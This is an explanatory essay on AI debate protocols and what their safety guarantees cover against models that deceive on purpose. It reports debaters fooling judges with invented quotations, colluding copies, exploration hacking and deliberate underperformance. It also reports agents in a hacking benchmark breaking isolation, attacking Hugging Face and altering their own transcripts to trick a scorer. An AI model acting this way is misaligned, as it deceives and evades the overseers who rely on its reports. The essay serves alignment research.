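Bob's behaviour was further from the honest strategy. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose only when the judge rejected them. He learned to attack nearly everything, sometimes by quibbling over the wording of the problem. Against a judge that could not reason at length, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. When his critiques had no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long ones. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players. Their limits of 50 to 150 words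 prevented this, but also leave Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

In the theorems, such bluffing is harmless because the judge checks the disputed step and gets it right. In this experiment, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Her answer could be right even if Bob found a real error in her reasoning, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well, but when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, whereas the proofs assume that a debater who can point to the flaw wins.

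They also assume that Bob can find it. Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People may be better judges of debates than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate led people, but not weaker models, to correct their judgments in an experiment where each participant judged a single debate. If the finding holds more widely, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps human judges. But reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can give, so models will probably keep giving most of them.

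### Critics that answer to other critics

DeepSeek avoided Bob's bad incentive by rewarding critics for accuracy. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a written proof and score it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its basic reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its score and s the score from a mathematician. A verifier that attacks a perfect proof and gives it 0 therefore earns nothing, whereas Bob profits if he can persuade the judge to reject one.

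Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 still gets the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they are not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

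The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its self-analysis).

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 by admitting that the proof is flawed and nothing by calling it perfect. The generator does best to predict whatever score the verifier gives and explain it well, so honest self-assessment is a dominant strategy, but only in the narrow sense that "honest" means agreeing with the verifier, which may be wrong.

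Li and colleagues describe this training as debate-like. The method meets one important condition of doubly efficient debate, because the generator writes out a full argument that a person could check. It doesn't meet most of the other conditions, as the table shows.

| | Guan and Hou | Kenton and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players with opposed rewards | only in part: the estimator is trained to match labels | yes | no: the verifier is trained to match scores |
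| Dispute narrowed to one small claim | yes | no | no |
| Who settles it | stronger models | a weaker model that debaters can fool | mathematicians at first, models later |
| Order of training | five estimator updates per prover update | both players together | verifier, then generator, in repeated rounds |

The results were still strong. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs and refined them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate analyses. Mathematicians graded the best proofs and judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Because people did the final grading, these scores cannot come merely from proofs that the verifier wrongly accepted.

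In the last two rounds of training, models supplied all the labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and further checks decided which reported flaws were real. If they confirmed none, the proof got a score of 1. This works well for flaws the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, all 64 analyses will miss it in only about one case in 850. But if the model cannot recognise a kind of flaw, the label of 1 will teach the next verifier to accept it. The generator starts from the verifier's weights, so it may well have the same blind spot. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but that comparison can reveal only flaws the experts notice.

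## What do the guarantees cover if the model deceives on purpose?

The models that fooled their judges in training did so because it raised their reward. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, Alice learned to impersonate the judge. A model that has its own aims and knows it is in training might instead lie even when lying lowers its reward, or behave well until it expects a lie to succeed.

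Soundness already accounts for a model that deceives on purpose. The sum-check verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most 2/101, whether the false polynomial comes from a software error or a plan to deceive, because the proof covers every message a prover could send. A deceptive model gains an advantage only if it can break one of the theorem's conditions, which concern the opponent, the separation between copies, the judge, the channel between prover and verifier, and the training.

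### An opponent with the same aims

Doubly efficient debate is sound only if Bob plays the honest strategy. The zero-sum reward keeps him honest only if the debaters have no goal besides maximizing it.

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one model. Alice defends a false claim, and Bob can see the flaw. The winner of the debate scores 1 and the loser scores −1. Having people believe the claim is also worth b points to each copy.

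| | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob exposes the flaw | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stays silent | 1 + b | −1 + b | 2b |

If b is greater than 2, Bob prefers to lose. The official scores still add up to zero, but the debaters' actual payoffs do not. Li and colleagues' claim that honesty is a dominant strategy has the same limitation, because a strategy is dominant only relative to particular payoffs.

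Some protocols depend on the opponent much less than others. A proof checker or a single-prover protocol has no opponent, and an ordinary program can sometimes play Bob in Li and colleagues' debate. Doubly efficient debate probably needs a Bob about as capable as Alice. A separately trained Bob would be less likely to share her aims, but the theorem for prover–estimator debate requires that he can run her strategy.

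### Copies that are supposed to be separate

Cross-examination relies on copies that cannot see each other's answers. Copies of a deceptive model can follow a common plan without communicating, but the theory allows for this because it counts such a plan as a strategy. Consistent answers help the honest side, since they commit Alice to details that Bob can attack. The guarantee fails if a copy learns what Bob has asked the others, because it can then adapt its answer.

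Keeping copies apart is an engineering problem, and the separation can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined one such failure in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answers.

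A prover's knowledge of the scorer would not by itself threaten an interactive proof, but tampering with the record the verifier reads would. METR found that agents had altered small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If debaters could do the same, the judge would be ruling on an inaccurate record of the debate.

Some agents also risked failing their own task so they could gather information for the group. The zero-sum argument for debate assumes that players will not make this kind of sacrifice.

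The incident shows that isolation can fail even when agents are only trying to pass a test. It did not involve a debate, and it does not show that the agents had a hidden long-term aim. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts were trying to trick an automated scorer, not people. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

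### A judge with blind spots

Suppose a judge would wrongly answer 1% of the questions that could end a debate. If debates end on random questions, the judge's mistakes affect 1% of debates. But if Alice knows what kind of question the judge gets wrong and can build her arguments around it, the mistakes could affect every debate in which she lies. An honest Bob can choose only among the subclaims she offers, and the theorems treat the judge's answer as correct.

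In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they focus on systematic ones. They point out that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debate, and that a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

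The model that stands in for the human judge during training could deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps to help the debater. Buhl and colleagues hope developers could show that the judge model is incapable of this. They leave open whether this argument would still work for a sufficiently capable judge.

Debaters could also lead people to questions unlike any they have considered before. A reader raised this concern in a comment on UK AISI's online version of the paper, and one of the authors broadly agreed. The author described a possible protocol that assumes people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions. If errors on such a share could reverse the result, the protocol outputs "uncertain". A deceptive Alice could then prevent an answer, but she could not use those errors to get a false one accepted. This protection works only if the assumed share is large enough,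 and assuming a larger share leaves more questions unanswered.

Experiments with judges have mostly tested a weaker opponent than a strategically deceptive model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for instance, prompted each debater to defend an assigned side and never concede. Such a debater may argue hard for a falsehood, but it doesn't choose which falsehoods to defend based on the judge's weaknesses.

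### Strategies that training never sees

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

(r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

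Suppose Bob writes eight critiques of a false claim. If one exposes the flaw and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4, so a single success gives a strong signal. If all eight earn 0, the rewards are all the same and Bob learns nothing from them.

If one in 100 of Bob's critiques exposes the flaw, training will soon have a success to reinforce. If only one in a million does, there is a 90% chance that he will write 100,000 critiques without a single success.

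Such a low rate may simply mean that Bob can't find the flaw. If he could find it but avoids doing so to influence what training reinforces, he is exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a debater could withhold a counterargument this way, leading the debate to a false conclusion. This can happen even if every strategy that earns the maximum reward is safe, because training never reaches those strategies.

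In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) provide the first experimental evidence. They trained models to underperform on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the hidden abilities with reinforcement learning. The models kept their scores low on those tasks while performing normally on related ones. In an earlier study by Greenblatt and colleagues, reinforcement learning had largely recovered hidden abilities, but those models only imitated a weaker model and did not reason about how to underperform.

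Jang and colleagues could detect their models by monitoring the reasoning, by monitoring only the actions, or by adding noise to the network's weights. Training the models on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. This would be harder in debate, because someone would need examples of the counterarguments that Bob withholds.

The experiment shows that a model trained to resist reinforcement learning can do so. Jang and colleagues also examined current frontier models without such training. When these models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when they got it from the prompt. The researchers conclude that the models can already reason about such strategies but have little tendency to act on them.

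Exploration hacking can happen even when training appears to succeed. A Bob who exposes most flaws but ignores those in one kind of argument could still earn a high reward, so the reward curve would look normal.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the system could sabotage research by producing false results, so the company trains it through debate to give correct answers.

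The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The debate theorems support the second claim. They would have to show that a debate gives nearly the same answer as a computation too large to run, in which judges rule on every branch of the argument. The developer would also need evidence that this computation usually gives the correct answer.

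Deliberate deception matters most for the first claim. A reward curve that has stopped rising does not show that the debaters have found their best strategies. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up substantially higher rewards.

Such a guarantee would also rule out the silent Bob from the payoff table, because he could earn more by exposing the flaw. A co-author gave this answer when a reader asked about collusion between debaters. It would be enough to measure missed rewards, without defining scheming or looking for hidden aims. But the rewards must be right, because if the judge has a blind spot, debaters that explore more thoroughly will become better at exploiting it.

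Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain this guarantee, and they call its absence a "major gap". One idea is to have a trusted model write many answers and check whether any earns a higher reward. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob to see whether her reward falls. But the trusted model might be too weak to find the better answer, and the new Bob might withhold it too. They expect to need new methods for examining the network's internals. They also say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium.

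*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. It argues that they tend to justify a finished system at deployment, when they should help people manage hazards throughout the system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which covers how to train the system and includes continued training during use.

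### Mistakes that people can survive

Further training corrects a mistake only after the system has made it. Let D be the greatest loss that one decision can cause, and k the number of decisions between training updates. A setting is low-stakes if Dk is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to

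Dk√T.

Suppose a bad decision does at most D = 1 unit of damage, updates come every 100 decisions, and the system makes 100 million decisions. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on total damage is 1 million units, or an average of 0.01 per decision. If one decision could destroy everything of value, D would equal the total value at stake, and the bound would allow all of it to be lost.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The developer then needs to estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose each 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1/1,000 chance of being bad. Sabotage that took ten bad actions would succeed in about one run in nine million, but if one were enough, 63% of runs would contain the necessary error.

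A deceptive model might instead concentrate its errors in one run. With 1,000 actions per run, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, enough to fill a whole run. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, and errors must not accumulate across runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent that accumulation, but Buhl and colleagues note that the system might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying model.

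In the comments on the online version, an author called the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the agent might tamper with the training process inside the data centre. The incident that METR investigated a year later makes that possibility harder to dismiss, though the data centre in the sketch would have no outside connection.

### One chosen error in a million decisions

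Suppose a model makes a million decisions, 100 of which would cause a catastrophe if it got them wrong. A limit of 1 error in 1,000 allows it 1,000 errors. The table compares a model that makes all 1,000 errors at random with one that makes a single error on purpose.

| | Random errors | One chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
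| Chance of a catastrophe | 9.5% | 100% |

A model that chooses when to fail can be far more dangerous than one that fails at random, even if it is a thousand times more accurate. In its research agenda, UK AISI explains that standard learning theory treats a model's remaining failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls which failures occur.

The limit on the error rate would have to be below one in a million to rule out the single chosen error. Testing would need about three million error-free decisions to show this with 95% confidence, and the result would mean little if the model could recognise a test. Proving it for prover–estimator debate is no easier, because the bound on Bob's size would be 2.5 billion times larger than for a guarantee that Alice is right 95% of the time.

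Under a worst-case guarantee of 1 in 1,000, by contrast, the one lie the model chooses to tell succeeds at most 0.1% of the time, however long the model waits for the right moment. Li and colleagues' protocol achieves such a bound through repetition, if Bob samples correctly and the judge is reliable.

UK AISI has two early ideas for high-stakes uses. Developers could apply the debate reward to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, or combine many outputs so that no decision depends on a single one. Both ideas help most when errors differ between outputs, so a flaw that a model puts in every output would remain.

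Even a model that makes no errors can pursue its own goals. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes a research assistant whose answers are all reasonable but consistently steer people away from a line of research it is trying to hide. If each of 100 requests has ten equally good answers, the model can choose among 10¹⁰⁰ combinations without saying anything false. Soundness doesn't protect against this, because there is no false claim to reject. UK AISI uses the term "unexploitable search" for a method, not yet available, that would prevent a model from using this freedom for its own purposes.

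### Does this solve the problem or move it?

An advantage of these methods is that they start from a prover that may lie, which few others do. A behavioural test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. A verifier's soundness does not depend on the prover's goals. Where a guarantee does depend on training, the safety case replaces the vague question of whether a model is scheming with the narrower question of whether it is passing up reward. A co-author of UK AISI's agenda found it encouraging that exploration hacking might make up a large part of the alignment problem, because exploration hacking might be tractable.

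A critic in the comments on the safety case thought that the hardest part of the problem remained unsolved. To rule out exploration hacking in every case, developers would have to get a model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify, including a password that people could check in a second but that training would never find by chance. The critic argued that a developer who could do this would already have solved most of the alignment problem. But handling some cases, at some levels of capability, seemed very doable to the critic.

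The critic seems to be right about worst-case guarantees. A proof that assumes a trained Bob will reveal every flaw he can find assumes something about his aims. The objection is weaker where an ordinary program can do Bob's job or a proof checker makes him unnecessary, because a hostile model then cannot get a false claim accepted by withholding effort.

### The gaps on AISI's list

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open problems in the theory of debate. Several concern prover–estimator debate, including how large Bob has to be, whether stability is defined correctly, and how to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination. In 2026, researchers made progress on the first two, with Li and colleagues' much simpler Bob and the corrected definition of stability.

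AISI also asks for protocols that withstand systematic human error and for ways to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Another goal is a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. The current theorems guarantee nothing about questions that debate cannot settle correctly, but a suitable definition might at least ensure that the model gives its best guess on them.

The institute also wanted more experiments, with both people and AI systems. Guan and Hou have since trained debaters, as have Kenton and colleagues, but neither team tested a model that was trying to keep training from changing its aims.

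For high-stakes use, UK AISI asks how to ensure that the errors left after training have no pattern that could be used against people. The debate theorems limit the number of errors but don't rule out such a pattern.

Jang and colleagues' deliberately resistant models are the kind of test case that UK AISI had requested for exploration hacking. AISI also wants a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. It suggests the protocol might let debaters extend solutions that are correct but not the best possible, so that a debater could not keep a better answer out of training by withholding it.
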